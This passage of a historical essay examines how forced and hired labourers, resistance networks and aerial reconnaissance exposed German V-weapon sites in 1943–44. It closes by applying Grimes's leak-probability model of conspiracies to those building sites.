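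The ramp did not have to point exactly at the target. Hill's *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948), his official despatch as commander of Britain's air defences, notes that the automatic pilot could turn the missile on to its course in the first moments of flight. It could therefore correct for a ramp that was one degree out, but a one-degree compass error would last for the whole flight and cause a miss of 3.5 km.

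### One design for all the sites

The Germans planned 96 of these sites, to be manned by a single regiment with enough crews to fire from 64 at once. Every site had to store, prepare and launch the same missile, so it made sense to give them all the same buildings. Contractors could reuse the drawings, and a crew could move to another site without learning a new layout. But one site's drawings then described all the others, as with the standard bunkers on the coast.

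The RAF had photographed similar sites as early as September, when they were less complete, and nobody had recognised them. After Bois Carré, the interpreters went back through the old pictures and ordered new ones. As Gruen (1998), in *Preemptive Defense*, tells it, they found ski sites all around the Pas-de-Calais once they knew exactly what to look for. The count rose quickly:

| Date | Ski sites identified |
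|---|---|
| Start of November 1943 | 1 |
| 12 November | 21 |
| 24 November | 38 |
| After the first week of the December survey | 64 |
| Third week of December | 75 |
| End of December | 88 |

The last figure is Hill's and the others come from The Army Air Forces in World War II. Agents were ahead of the photo interpreters for part of this time. When the interpreters had found 29 sites, agents had already given rough positions for another 70 to 80. The total is slightly more than the 96 sites the Germans planned, so the agents must have reported some places twice or included other kinds of building work.

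Sources give the final total of V-1 sites as either 96 or 104. According to the American official history, the Germans surveyed 150 sites, started 96 and finished only 22. The figure of 104 usually appears in accounts of Hollard's network and refers to V-1 "facilities". It may combine the 96 launching sites with the eight supply sites the Germans also built.

The standard design helped the Allies decide when to attack as well as where. NCAP describes a points system for judging how complete each site was. Such a system works only if every site has the same parts. The interpreters estimated that a site would take 120 to 140 days to build, and they put it on the bombing list once it was 70% complete.

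In January 1944 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, ordered copies of the German buildings to be built at Eglin Field in Florida so that the Americans could practise attacking them. Thousands of labourers worked twelve-hour shifts on the copies, which aircraft then attacked with every suitable weapon. The tests showed that fighters flying very low did the most damage for the least effort. British commanders kept to heavy bombers, partly because they suspected that the copies were stronger than the originals. It isn't clear whether the builders in Florida used anything from Comps, but the citation for Hollard's British medal, as given in Normandy Then and Now, credits his reports with making it possible to build models for planning the bombing.

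A copied plan could not give the positions of the other sites, which is why the cyclists and the photographic aircraft were still necessary.

### The bombing and the V-1 attack

Bombing of the ski sites began on 5 December 1943. On 24 December, 672 American heavy bombers attacked 24 of them. The Allies aimed about 3,200 tons of bombs at the sites that month and believed they had destroyed or badly damaged 21. German records captured later showed that only seven had been destroyed.

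By the end of March 1944 the Allies had destroyed nine sites and badly damaged another 35. The bombing then became much heavier. Hill states that most of the sites were unfit for use by the end of April and that the Germans never again had more than ten ready to fire. By 6 June, 83 of the 96 sites were counted as destroyed, although "destroyed" may have had a looser meaning by then. Only two ski sites ever launched a V-1.

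Much of this effort came too late to matter. From early January the Germans kept working on the ski sites only as a decoy while they built the modified sites elsewhere. The Allies dropped another 20,000 tons of bombs on the old sites between 1 January and 12 June, according to *The Flying Bomb*.

The V-1 attack came from the modified sites. In the early hours of 13 June the Germans launched ten missiles, of which four reached England, and one killed six people at Bethnal Green in London. The real offensive began on the night of 15 June. By noon the next day, the Germans had fired 244 missiles at London from 55 modified sites, and 73 reached Greater London. According to the second part of *The Flying Bomb*, an average of about a hundred missiles a day approached England over the following weeks, and roughly half reached London.

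### Did Hollard save London?

Lieutenant-General Brian Horrocks, who wrote the introduction to Martelli's book, called Hollard "literally the man who saved London". Lichfield repeats the claim and adds that without Hollard the war might have lasted years longer. Lichfield wrote his article while Hollard's sons and a French historian were campaigning for Hollard to get more recognition, and he gives little attention to anyone else's part in the discovery.

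There is a good case for the opposing view, that aircraft would have found the sites anyway. British photo interpreters had been under orders since January 1943 to look for unusual building work on the French coast. They had pictures of several sites by September, and on 21 October the RAF received orders to photograph the whole of northern France. The survey that began on 4 December covered almost every place where a ski site could have been. It's hard to believe that nearly a hundred sites with the same strange buildings would have escaped notice into 1944.

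But the September pictures also count in Hollard's favour, because the interpreters had them and did not recognise what they showed until an agent directed them to Bois Carré. Agents' reports probably brought the discovery forward by several weeks, and perhaps by a month or two. Hollard's network deserves a large share of the credit, though some of the reports may have come from others.

Those weeks would have mattered a great deal if the missiles had been ready. In early November the Germans expected to finish 88 sites by mid-December, when they had hoped to open fire. But large-scale production of the V-1 had begun only in late September, and the missile still had serious faults. General Erich Heinemann, who took command of the V-weapons in December, thought it might be ready in May or June. So even if the Allies had not found the sites until January, they would still have had months to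 bomb them. Lichfield attributes the six-month delay in the attack to the bombing, but problems with the missile caused most of it.

The Germans also still had enough places to fire from after the bombing. The original plan was to fire from 64 sites at once, and on 12 June 1944 the regiment had 54 or 55 modified sites fitted with launching equipment. Losing the ski sites' protected storage probably hurt them more, because crews at the modified sites depended on missiles brought from depots, and Allied attacks on the railways made deliveries difficult. *The Flying Bomb* also allows that Heinemann might have used the ski sites after all if nobody had bombed them. London might then have suffered a heavier attack in June, but there is no good way to estimate how much heavier.

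## Seeing without understanding: forced labourers at Peenemünde and other secret sites

Hollard walked on to a V-1 site with a compass, and Comps worked in a site's drawing office. By contrast, the foreign labourers at Peenemünde, on the Baltic island of Usedom, saw the place every day but handled no plans, and the Germans had no reason to tell them what it was for.

The German army was developing the V-2 at Peenemünde, a rocket about 46 feet long that took off upright, and the air force was testing the V-1 next door. The army began test launches in June 1942, and the air force first launched a V-1 from the ground that December. A labourer who heard a roar and saw something disappear over the sea could easily have thought there was only one weapon.

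### A censored letter

Léon-Henri Roth, from Echternach in Luxembourg, was about twenty when the Germans caught him starting a resistance cell and sent him to Peenemünde as a civilian forced labourer. He could write to his family, but a censor read the letters, and in the first one blotted out the name of the place and cut out a whole page.

Roth's father, Léon, was a courier for the Belgian resistance. Since the summer of 1942 he had also been in touch with Clarence, a Belgian network that supplied intelligence to SIS. He told his contact, a policeman named Adolphe Godart, about the missing page. The censor had kept the name secret, but the page's removal showed that there was something to hide. Godart asked London about it, and London replied that it was extremely important to find out where the son was working.

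Roth then began posting his letters in the nearby town of Zinnowitz, where they escaped the censor. The next letter contained a sketch map of the works on Usedom and described tests of an "aerial torpedo" that moved under its own power and sounded like an approaching squadron of heavy bombers. His father hid the originals and gave copies to the Clarence agents who came to the Belgian border. He hoped this would protect his son if the Germans caught the agents, presumably because the copies were not in Roth's handwriting.

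Much of this comes from popular histories written in the 1970s, so the exchange with London may have been less neat than it sounds. But a secret British report of July 1943 does mention the noise, describing a motor-driven torpedo released over the beach "with the noise of a squadron at low altitude".

Later accounts usually take Roth's description to be of the V-2, but it fits the V-1 at least as well. The V-2 rocket climbed almost straight up and was soon out of earshot, whereas the V-1 flying bomb stayed low and its engine ran for the whole flight. Roth probably described what he heard quite accurately, but his description was not enough to identify the weapon.

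When Roth came home in 1943, the British offered to fly him out from a secret airstrip. He refused because he feared what the Gestapo would do to his family. He later served in the German navy, deserted in March 1945, and died when American troops fired on the German car in which he was escaping.

### The Luxembourg sketches

Other Luxembourgers at Peenemünde reported through a group around Fernand Schwachtgen, a doctor who used the cover name "John the Blind". At least one account lists a "Dr Schwagen" among the labourers, which seems to confuse Schwachtgen, who collected the reports, with the men who wrote them. Pierre Ginter is named alongside Schwachtgen as a member of the resistance, but it is unclear whether he ever worked on the island.

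The group's first sketch is supposed to have reached British intelligence on 5 January 1943 and to have concerned the V-1. The air force had fired the first V-1 from a ramp at Peenemünde only twelve days earlier, on 24 December, and it flew about 3,000 yards. A sketch drawn after that launch would have had to travel from the Baltic to Luxembourg and on to London in less than two weeks. The group's sketch may have shown a ramp or buildings rather than the missile, or someone may have added the V-1 label later, since nobody used that name in January 1943.

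The British official history is inconclusive. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* refers to informants who linked rocket trials more precisely with Peenemünde in early 1943, and the Luxembourg sketch could have been part of that evidence. But the history mentions no definite report of a winged weapon before June.

The evidence for June is stronger. On 4 June a network called Famille Martin passed on more sketches, this time of north-western Usedom, with further details of the research station. Back to Normandy's *On Fri. 04 Jun 1943 A Luxembourg national working at Peenemünde*, a short entry on a hobby website, summarises a labourer's report of the same date. The labourer described a rocket 10 metres long with a range of 150 to 250 km, fuelled by "bottles containing gas".

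Two more reports came through Spain from Trassenheide, the camp where the Luxembourgers lived. They identified a "rocket assembly hall", an "experimental pit" and a "launching tower". The labourers could not have learned those names just by looking at the buildings, so someone must have told them or they had picked them up from talk in the camp. By June, then, at least some of them had a rough idea of what the buildings were for.

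The sketches mattered because the British already had photographs they could not interpret. A Spitfire had photographed Peenemünde in May 1942, and the pictures showed three large circular embankments. According to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra*, the interpreters could not tell what the embankments were for and put the pictures aside. Photographs from more flights in early 1943 showed a lot of new building but did not reveal its purpose.

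The museum calls the Luxembourg workers' report and sketch map part of a "major breakthrough" in June. R. V. Jones of the Air Ministry used them with other reports when he studied the photographs closely and identified large rockets in them. The labourers deserve only part of the credit, because the photographs had also improved. A flight on 12 June happened to photograph a rocket lying in the open, and another on 23 June photographed two. But a rough map with the right buildings marked would have helped Jones choose which parts of a very large site to examine first.

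### What came from Polish labourers

Poland's main resistance force, the Home Army, also reported on Peenemünde. The best-documented Polish source was a soldier in the German army, although popular accounts often credit Polish forced labourers with the information.

Roman Träger's family lived in Bydgoszcz and had Austrian ancestry. After the invasion he and his father, Augustyn, took German citizenship, partly to avoid expulsion and partly as cover for spying. The German army then drafted Roman, who served on Usedom as a non-commissioned officer in communications. He could move around much of the site, including the test area, and sketched the main buildings. In May 1943 Augustyn took the reports to the Home Army's intelligence section in Warsaw. It forwarded them to the Polish government in exile in London, which passed them to the British.

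A signals NCO had far better access than a labourer. He could compare different parts of the station, and being in uniform gave him an obvious reason to be there. The Home Army had an expert, the glider designer Antoni Kocjan, who could assess such reports before they left Warsaw.

The British copies of the Polish files later disappeared, which made Träger's part easy to overlook. One microfilm survived because Hanna Mickiewicz, who had worked for Home Army intelligence, sewed it into a corset. She kept quiet about it until 1991 because she feared the communist authorities, and by then sweat had made some of the frames unreadable.

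The London archive that kept the Home Army's dispatches holds nothing on the V-weapons from 1942, so some Polish writers seem to be wrong in claiming that London had Polish reports on Peenemünde that early. The British were already investigating Peenemünde when Träger's map left for Warsaw in May 1943, so accounts that say the map led to the bombing also go too far.

Polish labourers at Peenemünde worked under constant supervision and feared punishment for the smallest mistake, according to Porta Polonica, a website on the history of Poles in Germany. Some occasionally tried to slow the work down. Others formed a resistance group with Dutch workers and met Carl Lampert, an Austrian priest, and Johannes ter Morsche, a Dutch communist who lived in Zinnowitz. They may well have discussed what they saw on the site. But the labourers' reports that can be traced to London before the raid came from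 Luxembourgers.

After the raid the Germans moved rocket testing to Blizna in southern Poland, and Polish intelligence became much more important. Most of the sources were again not labourers. Farmers told the Home Army about the tests, and its members hurried to collect fragments of fallen rockets before German patrols arrived. A man code-named "Makary" crawled up to the railway and saw something like a "monstrous torpedo" under a tarpaulin, with SS guards around it.

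### What London knew before the raid

Keith Jeffery's official history of MI6 (2010) includes a tip-off from forced labourers at Peenemünde among several sources behind the raid. The other sources matter because the investigation was well under way before the June reports arrived.

An anonymous German letter to the British embassy in Oslo named Peenemünde in November 1939. In 1941 the scientist Paul Rosbaud and a Norwegian agent, Sverre Bergh, sent a detailed description of the station, but the British largely ignored it. Late in 1942 an agent the British did not yet trust reported rocket trials near Swinemünde, the nearest port. By 11 April 1943 the War Office was worried enough to warn the Chiefs of Staff. The government then put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, in charge of investigating the threat.

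One of the best-known clues came from General Wilhelm von Thoma, whom the British had captured in North Africa. On 22 March 1943 hidden microphones recorded him telling another prisoner that he had once seen the launch of a huge rocket. Some people doubt this story because his name does not appear in the declassified files, and suggest that the British made it up to protect their Belgian and Luxembourg sources. But *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* mentions a high-ranking prisoner who was "unwittingly indiscreet", which fits a secretly recorded general very well.

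Even if the story is true, Thoma could add little about Peenemünde. He dated the launch to about 1936 or 1937, when the army's rocket team was based at Kummersdorf, near Berlin, and the Baltic station was only being planned or built. He knew that the army was serious about large rockets, but he probably did not know where it was now testing them. The labourers did, although they were unsure about the weapon.

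Jones's section compiled the evidence in a report dated 26 June 1943. Its summary, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), lists secret agents, prisoners of war and photographs as the three main types of source. The labourers' letters presumably fall under secret agents. The summary concludes that the Germans had definitely been developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde and could not have planted all the evidence.

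Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, still suspected a hoax. At a meeting of ministers and military chiefs on 29 June, he argued that the Germans were unlikely to leave real rockets lying about uncamouflaged, and that they might be hiding something else, such as a flying bomb. Sandys replied that a hoax would be absurd if its most likely result was a heavy raid on a valuable research station. The rockets were real, but there was also a flying bomb, as Cherwell had suggested.

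Jones told the committee that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental stations, which made it worth bombing whoever was right about the rocket. By the end of May, Sandys had already recommended an attack, so the Luxembourg report of 4 June can't have prompted the idea. The report probably made the decision easier by helping Jones find the rockets in the photographs.

Other reports came too late to affect the choice of target. Léon Faye, a leading French agent, brought a detailed account of Peenemünde to England on 16 August, after the committee had approved the raid.

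Almost 600 bombers attacked on the night of 17–18 August. Some of the early markers fell too far south, and bombs hit the labourers' camp at Trassenheide. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* gives a total of 735 dead. Other estimates put the number of foreign labourers killed at 500 to 600, which would make them most of the dead. The museum's account puts the delay to the V-2 at about two months.

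### Prisoners in the rocket factory

The Germans moved V-2 production to the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen in central Germany. Prisoners from Dora, the concentration camp beside it, dug the tunnels and later built the rockets. More than 10,000 of them spent over six months digging, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor*.

When rocket assembly began in January 1944, most of the men who had dug the tunnels were too weak for it or lacked the training. The SS therefore brought in prisoners it had selected in other camps, as the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial describes. A prisoner on the assembly line in March knew that he was building a rocket, while a man digging a tunnel the previous November might not have known what would go into it.

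Very few of these prisoners could get word out. In April 1944, however, Allied intelligence received a report from two Polish prisoners that sixty flat wagons had left the plant and that "three cars had two rockets each in them".

Taken literally, this means that the train carried six rockets. But a V-2 was longer than an ordinary flat wagon, and the Germans usually loaded two rockets across three wagons. If the prisoners meant that every three wagons held two rockets, the sixty wagons carried forty. The difference may have come from a single word omitted in translation. To estimate production from this count, an analyst would have needed to know how the Germans loaded V-2s.

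Still, the two Poles could report that the train carried rockets, which was hard to establish from the air. Aerial photographs of the railway near the factory in October 1944 showed only shadows consistent with wagons carrying V-2s.

### A gun that looked like a rocket site

At Mimoyecques, a hamlet between Calais and Boulogne, the Allies mistook a gun site for a rocket site. The Germans were digging long sloping shafts, all pointed towards London, into a chalk hill there for the V-3, a gun with barrels more than 100 metres long. Extra charges along each barrel were meant to speed up the shell as it passed.

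British photo interpreters reported on the site on 28 September 1943. Allied bombers first attacked it on 5 November as a suspected V-2 launching bunker, and the Allies learned its real purpose only after capturing it in 1944.

The mistake was reasonable, given what the British expected to find. In a paper of April 1943, the War Office had imagined a rocket that needed a launcher about a hundred yards long. Sandys wrote in a report of 26 August, published as *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943), that the firing sites would most probably be served by rail. Mimoyecques had a railway, like the bunker at Watten, and its shafts were roughly as long as the launcher the War Office had imagined.

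A labourer's honest description would probably have strengthened the mistaken theory that the site was for rockets. He could have confirmed the tunnels, the railway and the slope of the shafts, all of which fitted that theory. The V-3 had a bore of about six inches (15 cm), while the rocket in the Peenemünde photographs was six or seven feet thick. Anyone who saw a section of barrel could therefore have ruled out the rocket by measuring it, but he would have had to know that the width mattered.

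The Allies still bombed the right hill. As at Peenemünde, they could decide that a site was dangerous without understanding it, although a better understanding would have helped them judge how urgent the threat was and which part to hit.

### What a labourer could get right

The labourer's report of 4 June gave a more accurate length for the V-2 than the British estimates made before the June photographs. The official estimates here come from *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, except the air intelligence figures, which come from the report of 26 June.

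| Date in 1943 | Who made the estimate | Length | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | War Office, on technical advice | 95 ft | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| 14 May | Sandys | 20 ft | 70 tons | Up to 10 tons |
| 4 June | Luxembourg labourer | 33 ft | Not given | Not given |
| 26 June | Air intelligence | 38 ft | 40–80 tons | Not given |
| 28 June | Sandys | 38 ft | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons |
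| | *The actual V-2* | *46 ft* | *Nearly 13 tons* | *Just under 1 ton* |

A labourer who had walked past a rocket could compare it with a lorry or a hut, so one would expect his estimate of its size to be off by about a quarter. Locations were even easier to report, because he knew which buildings stood where and the British could check his sketch against a photograph.

A labourer's count of trains could also be useful if he described exactly what they carried. People outside the fence could provide this information too. On 10 June 1944 a Belgian agent reported 33 wagons carrying 99 V-1s through Ghent, three days before the first V-1s were fired at London. Noise was less useful because it showed only that an engine was running and sometimes when. The sound that Roth compared to a squadron of bombers could have come from either weapon.

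The labourer saw the rocket leave but not where it landed, so the range of 150 to 250 km must have come from talk. The figure happened to be about right, since the first fully successful V-2 flight had covered about 190 km, but London had no way to tell it from false rumour. Other informants put the warhead at anything from a quarter of a ton to ten tons.

The weight shows how much depended on interpretation. Most of the British experts assumed that the rocket burned cordite, a solid explosive used in guns. A cylinder 38 feet long and 7 feet wide has a volume of

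π × (1.07 m)² × 11.6 m ≈ 41 m³

and cordite weighs about 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, so a cylinder full of it would weigh about 66 tonnes. That is a crude sum, but it lands inside both of the June estimates. The actual rocket burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, which it carried in light tanks, and it weighed about a fifth as much.

This error led the Ministry of Home Security to calculate that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people, and the government made plans to move 100,000 people out of London. Because experts had overestimated the rocket's weight, the labourers' true reports also became less believable. A sixty-ton rocket would be hard to move and would seem to need an enormous launcher, so sceptics could easily doubt that the Germans would bother with one.

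Jones drew a general lesson from cases like this in *Scientific Intelligence*, a 1947 lecture that the CIA later reprinted. He argued that a technical expert should count as one more source, who "spies on the laws of nature" and can be wrong like any other. If the expert disagrees with the rest of the evidence, someone should check the evidence again and then check the expert. Jones was defending his own job, since he thought independent scientists trained in intelligence should have the last word. But the rocket case supports him, because "bottles containing gas", although vague, fitted liquid oxygen much better than cordite.

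Identifying the fuel took another year. The Home Army reported by radio on 12 June 1944 that the rocket used liquid oxygen. The next day a test rocket from Peenemünde went astray and crashed in Sweden. British engineers at Farnborough examined the wreckage and found a fuel pump with no lubricant, which made sense if the very cold liquid passing through it kept it cool. A labourer could have carried such a pump every day without noticing that it had no lubricant. Once the engineers knew the fuel, they could work out that the warhead weighed no more than two tons.

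## Who had a reason to report, and who had a way

The prisoners who built V-2s in the tunnels near Nordhausen had every reason to help the Allies, but hardly any of them could get a message out. A French mason working on a bunker near his village could talk to anyone he liked in the evening, but he had a wage and a family to think about. So a project will not necessarily leak just because its workers are unwilling. The full argument needs six premises:

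1. The project needs people on the site.
2. Those people learn something useful there.
3. At least one of them wants to tell the enemy.
4. That person has a route by which the information can reach the Allies.
5. Whoever receives the report believes it.
6. The receiver acts on it in time.

The Organisation Todt needed workers, and even labourers could learn the positions and dimensions of what they were building. For that information to leak, one person had to have both a motive to report it and a way to pass it on. The leak then harmed the Germans only if the Allies believed it and acted in time, as the U-boat bases and Watten show.

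### Reasons to talk and reasons to keep quiet

Many workers had something to lose if they displeased the Germans. Lemmes concludes that French building firms worked for the occupiers mainly because the occupiers had made it in their interest, and less because of direct coercion or political sympathy. A firm could turn down a German contractor's offer without punishment, but it risked losing its equipment if it was unwilling to carry out German orders. In late summer 1942, the German official in charge of construction guaranteed that French firms in the building programme and their staff would not have to work in Germany, which gave employers and workers a shared reason to keep the Germans satisfied.

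These incentives worked. By value, French industry carried out more than 60% of the German orders it received, even though many came late and sabotage, air raids and energy shortages delayed production. In his later book on the OT in France and Italy, Lemmes argues that the organisation could not have mobilised so many people without local administrations and companies, and that the system functioned quite well despite its reputation for chaos.

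Most of the workers are not known to have reported anything. Some informants surely left no trace, since a man who told his brother-in-law how thick a roof was would not appear in a network's files. But even a thousand unrecorded informants would have been at most half a percent of the OT's workers in France.

Some people with families still passed on intelligence. In *Services de renseignements et société*, Debruyne (2001) studied the files of 1,044 members of Tégal, a Belgian intelligence network. The typical member was a married man of 36 with two children and a salaried rather than a manual job. People in their thirties, who tended to have the heaviest family responsibilities, made up 39% of recruits in 1941 and 27% over the whole war.

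Compulsory labour could also give people a reason to report. People aged 20 to 24 made up about one in fifteen of Tégal's recruits at the start of the war and almost one in five in 1944. Debruyne thinks the hated labour service probably contributed to the rise. But a young man who went into hiding to avoid working on a building site could not report on it.

Reporting was dangerous. The Germans arrested 214 of Tégal's members, about a fifth, and 65 members died during their service. Debruyne puts losses across the Belgian intelligence and action services at about 10%. Clarence lost a smaller share, with 43 killed out of about 1,547 people, according to The Spectator. In northern France, anyone who reported on a V-1 site risked being brought before a special German tribunal in Arras, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The guardian angel of the V1s*. A labourer who once answered a friend's question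 presumably ran a smaller risk than a regular agent, but he had no way of knowing how much risk he was taking.

### Finding someone to tell

A worker who wanted to report usually had to know someone in touch with a network already, because a stranger who claimed to have contacts in London might be working for the Germans, like the false police inspector who fooled Brunet's group in Caen. Léon-Henri Roth's letters from Peenemünde reached London because his father happened to be in touch with the Clarence network. Other labourers there must have written home too, but few can have had a father with such contacts.

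Debruyne's study suggests that these contacts were uneven. The Tégal network recruited largely through its members' existing social circles, so it was far from a cross-section of Belgian society. In one sector run by a priest, 8.5% of the members were clergy. For most of the war, about 30% of the network's members were Flemish, but the heads of its sectors in Flanders were all French speakers or bilingual. A Catholic clerk in Liège was probably more likely to know someone in Tégal than a Flemish-speaking labourer was, regardless of what either thought of the Germans.

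Guarded prisoners had much more trouble getting information out. A prisoner had to find someone who could leave the site, such as a hired worker or a driver, and that person then needed a contact. Either of them might refuse, talk carelessly or get caught. Jewish workers from Belgium threw notes from trains, but these were for their families, and no network was waiting to collect them. Hired locals went home every night and could avoid most of these difficulties, but they usually had less reason to report.

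The networks had to find routes of their own. Tégal had no radio operator until January 1943, and its papers travelled to England through France, Spain and Portugal, which could take several weeks. A report on a concrete roof lost little value in that time, but by spring 1944 the Allies needed news of troops and guns much faster. Nord, who had headed a French network, recalled in *My Comrades Are Dead* (1963) that a little intelligence with a good connection was then worth far more than a large amount that nobody could send.

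### Recruiting a worker or sending one

Networks could approach people who already worked for the Germans. Tégal did this in factories, where labourers, clerks and even managers reported to it. Its sources on the coast included fishermen and a diver. Someone already in the job needed no cover story, but approaching them was risky because the recruiter did not yet know how they would react.

A placed agent, by contrast, already had a reason to report and a way to do it, and needed only to get hired. The OT's constant shortage of workers must have made that fairly easy for labourers. Getting a particular job was harder but could be worth the effort, as it was for André Comps at Bois Carré.

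René Vandermeulen, one of the best-documented labourers of this kind, took a job at the German air base at Saint-Trond in Belgium in 1941 on the orders of his section chief, and drew a plan of it. After the section joined Tégal, his chief told him to steal the instructions issued to the airmen. Following two failed attempts, he hid on the base on the night of 12 April 1942, opened the cockpit of a night fighter and took all the papers he found. At dawn he cycled to his chief's house, handed them over and returned to the base for his day's work.

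In June, R. V. Jones found among the papers a map of the searchlights in the southern half of Belgium. With other reports, it helped him understand how the Germans found and attacked British bombers at night. Churchill later wrote that the map had been stolen from the German officer in charge of the searchlights. Debruyne says that Tégal's chief, Pierre Hauman, reportedly tried to claim the idea for himself after the war. If Vandermeulen could be left out of the story of a map that Churchill called vital, labourers who reported less important things were probably left out too.

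Much less is known about Henri Dobert, whom the OT hired to work on the Atlantic Wall. He belonged to a group linked to the French section of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage and supported resistance from Britain. He was responsible for information on building work and troop movements around Cabourg and Houlgate, on the Normandy coast. The Gestapo arrested him, and the Germans shot him near Rouen on 9 December 1943, when he was 28. It is unclear how much he reported, or whether his group sent him to the OT or recruited him once he worked there.

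Other members of the resistance took jobs with the OT, surveyed the defences and sent the results to England by carrier pigeon, according to D-Day Overlord's *Todt Organization (TO)*, which names none of them. Only someone who already had a pigeon from England could have sent reports this way, since the birds fly only to their home loft.

Getting hired did not guarantee access. Jan Szreder, an engineer who spied for the Polish Home Army, volunteered through the OT as a labourer and carried food supplies near Peenemünde. Poland in Exile's *The Underground War Against the V-1 and V-2s* reports that he got no closer than the village of Zinnowitz, where he noted deliveries of equipment and overheard talk about flying bombs. Roman Träger, who wore a German uniform, saw far more. Szreder's cover also hurt his standing with other Poles, who regarded people who volunteered to work for Germany as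 traitors.

### Belgians in northern France

Belgian networks were well placed to use workers on the French coast as sources, but there is little direct evidence that they did. The Zéro network had about 3,000 members and many branches in France, and these branches also carried other Belgian networks' reports. According to Debruyne, nobody had written a full study of Zéro as of 2001.

In *Behind enemy lines*, Fry describes how Clarence sent agents across the border into northern France, where they were particularly active along the coast and near German defences. Clarence's reports also gave the positions of V-1 installations. Fry mentions no building workers among the sources, and an agent could have learned a position from a farmer or by cycling past. The best-known link between Clarence and a foreign labourer is Roth, who was working in Germany.

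Historians had done almost no research on the Belgian workers before Seberechts's *Organisation Todt* (2026), which covers forced labourers, adventurers, people trying to rebuild their lives and committed Nazis. With Nazis among the workers, a Belgian who wanted to pass on information had to be careful about which of his countrymen he trusted.

### Poles in the mining towns

About half a million Poles had moved to France in the 1920s and 1930s, many of them to work in the northern mines. Poland in Exile's *Operation MONIKA* lists 90,000 Poles in the Nord and 105,000 in the Pas-de-Calais, where many of the V-weapon sites were. This gave Polish workers in the OT a possible way to pass on information that other workers lacked. A Polish worker who spoke no French could talk to a Polish miner in a language that most of the Germans around them did not understand.

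The miner might also know someone in POWN (the Polish Organisation for the Struggle for Independence), a Polish resistance organisation. In February 1944 it had 561 five-person sections, or about 2,800 people, in 131 places in the Lille area. During the war POWN sent London 2,100 items of military, political and general information, but it is unclear how many came from building workers. The Germans caught about 200 of its members. The organisation was short of radios, and it put much of its effort into preparing sabotage for the Allied invasion.

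The most impressive claim is about Władysław Ważny, a Polish officer who parachuted into France in March 1944 and worked with a cell linked to POWN. Poland in Exile credits his team with finding 59 V-1 launching sites and the V-3 gun site at Mimoyecques. British photo interpreters had found most of the ski sites before he arrived, so most of the 59 were presumably modified sites, for which local informants would have been more valuable. The Allies had also bombed Mimoyecques before he arrived, so his team cannot have discovered it.

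Ważny's sources are mostly unnamed. His team may well have relied on men building the sites, but it could also have relied on miners and railwaymen who lived nearby. Even accounts of his capture differ. Malcher, in *SOE Polish Section (EU/P) Wladslaw Wazny in France*, reports one version in which Ważny was hit several times in a gunfight and another in which he was shot in the leg while climbing a garden wall.

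Some Polish workers eventually deserted from the OT, often in whole groups, and joined Polish units fighting alongside the French. By then they could tell the resistance whatever they knew, although the Allied armies were about to reach many of the sites anyway.

### The chance that at least one worker reports

Even if very few workers reported, a large site might still leak because it took only one. Suppose that each of N workers has the same chance, p, of getting a report out, and that each decides independently. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

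1 − (1 − p)^N

For a site with 300 workers, this gives the following results. The values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for OT workers.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 300 people decide separately, p = 1% | 95% |
| 300 people decide separately, p = 0.1% | 26% |
| Ten groups each decide as one, p = 1% per group | 10% |

The last row could describe work gangs that followed a trusted foreman, or prisoners who kept one another quiet because they feared collective punishment. The Poles who deserted together also made something like a group decision. Counting each worker as a separate risk can therefore greatly exaggerate the chance of a leak.

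Motive and route both affect p. If half of a group of prisoners would report but only one in 500 has a route, p is 0.1%. It is also 0.1% for hired locals if one in 50 wants to report and one in 20 of those has a route. The Germans would need to cut off the prisoners' few contacts but keep the locals content or afraid.

Workers on one site might also share a route. Suppose a network has a contact at one site in twenty, and any worker there can use him. If one worker in fifty wants to report, a site with 300 workers almost certainly has someone willing. But the chance of a report is only about 5%, because 95% of the sites have no contact, and adding workers to those sites would not help if none of them knew anyone in a network. If each worker instead had a separate one-in-twenty chance of having a route, the chance of a report would be the 26% in the table.

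The 96 ski sites were all built to one design. Even if each had only a 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaked would be above 99%, assuming that the contacts were spread independently.

### Grimes's model of leaking conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to estimate how long a large group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In his model p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, and a single leak is enough. He treats φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N as the average number of such leaks per year, so the chance of exposure within t years is

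L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes took his values of p from three American scandals. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People | Years | Lowest estimate of p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
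| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable, but this depends heavily on the value used. A thousand people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for about 170 years at the lowest value and about three years at the highest.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. Its formula works only if the number of conspirators stays constant, but Grimes also applied it to groups that shrank as people died. His graphs then showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. In Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, he replaced φt with the sum of the risk over the whole period:

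L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

Grimes maintained that his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected form. The journal's handling editor also expected the conclusions to survive, in an exchange between Bauch and mjrobbins (2016) in *Reader Comments*. His critic replied that if a major error made no difference to the conclusion, one had to ask whether the method tested anything.

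Oddly, the corrected model still never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even for a million conspirators, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. This limit hardly matters when the risk is small, as it is for 300 people at Grimes's values.

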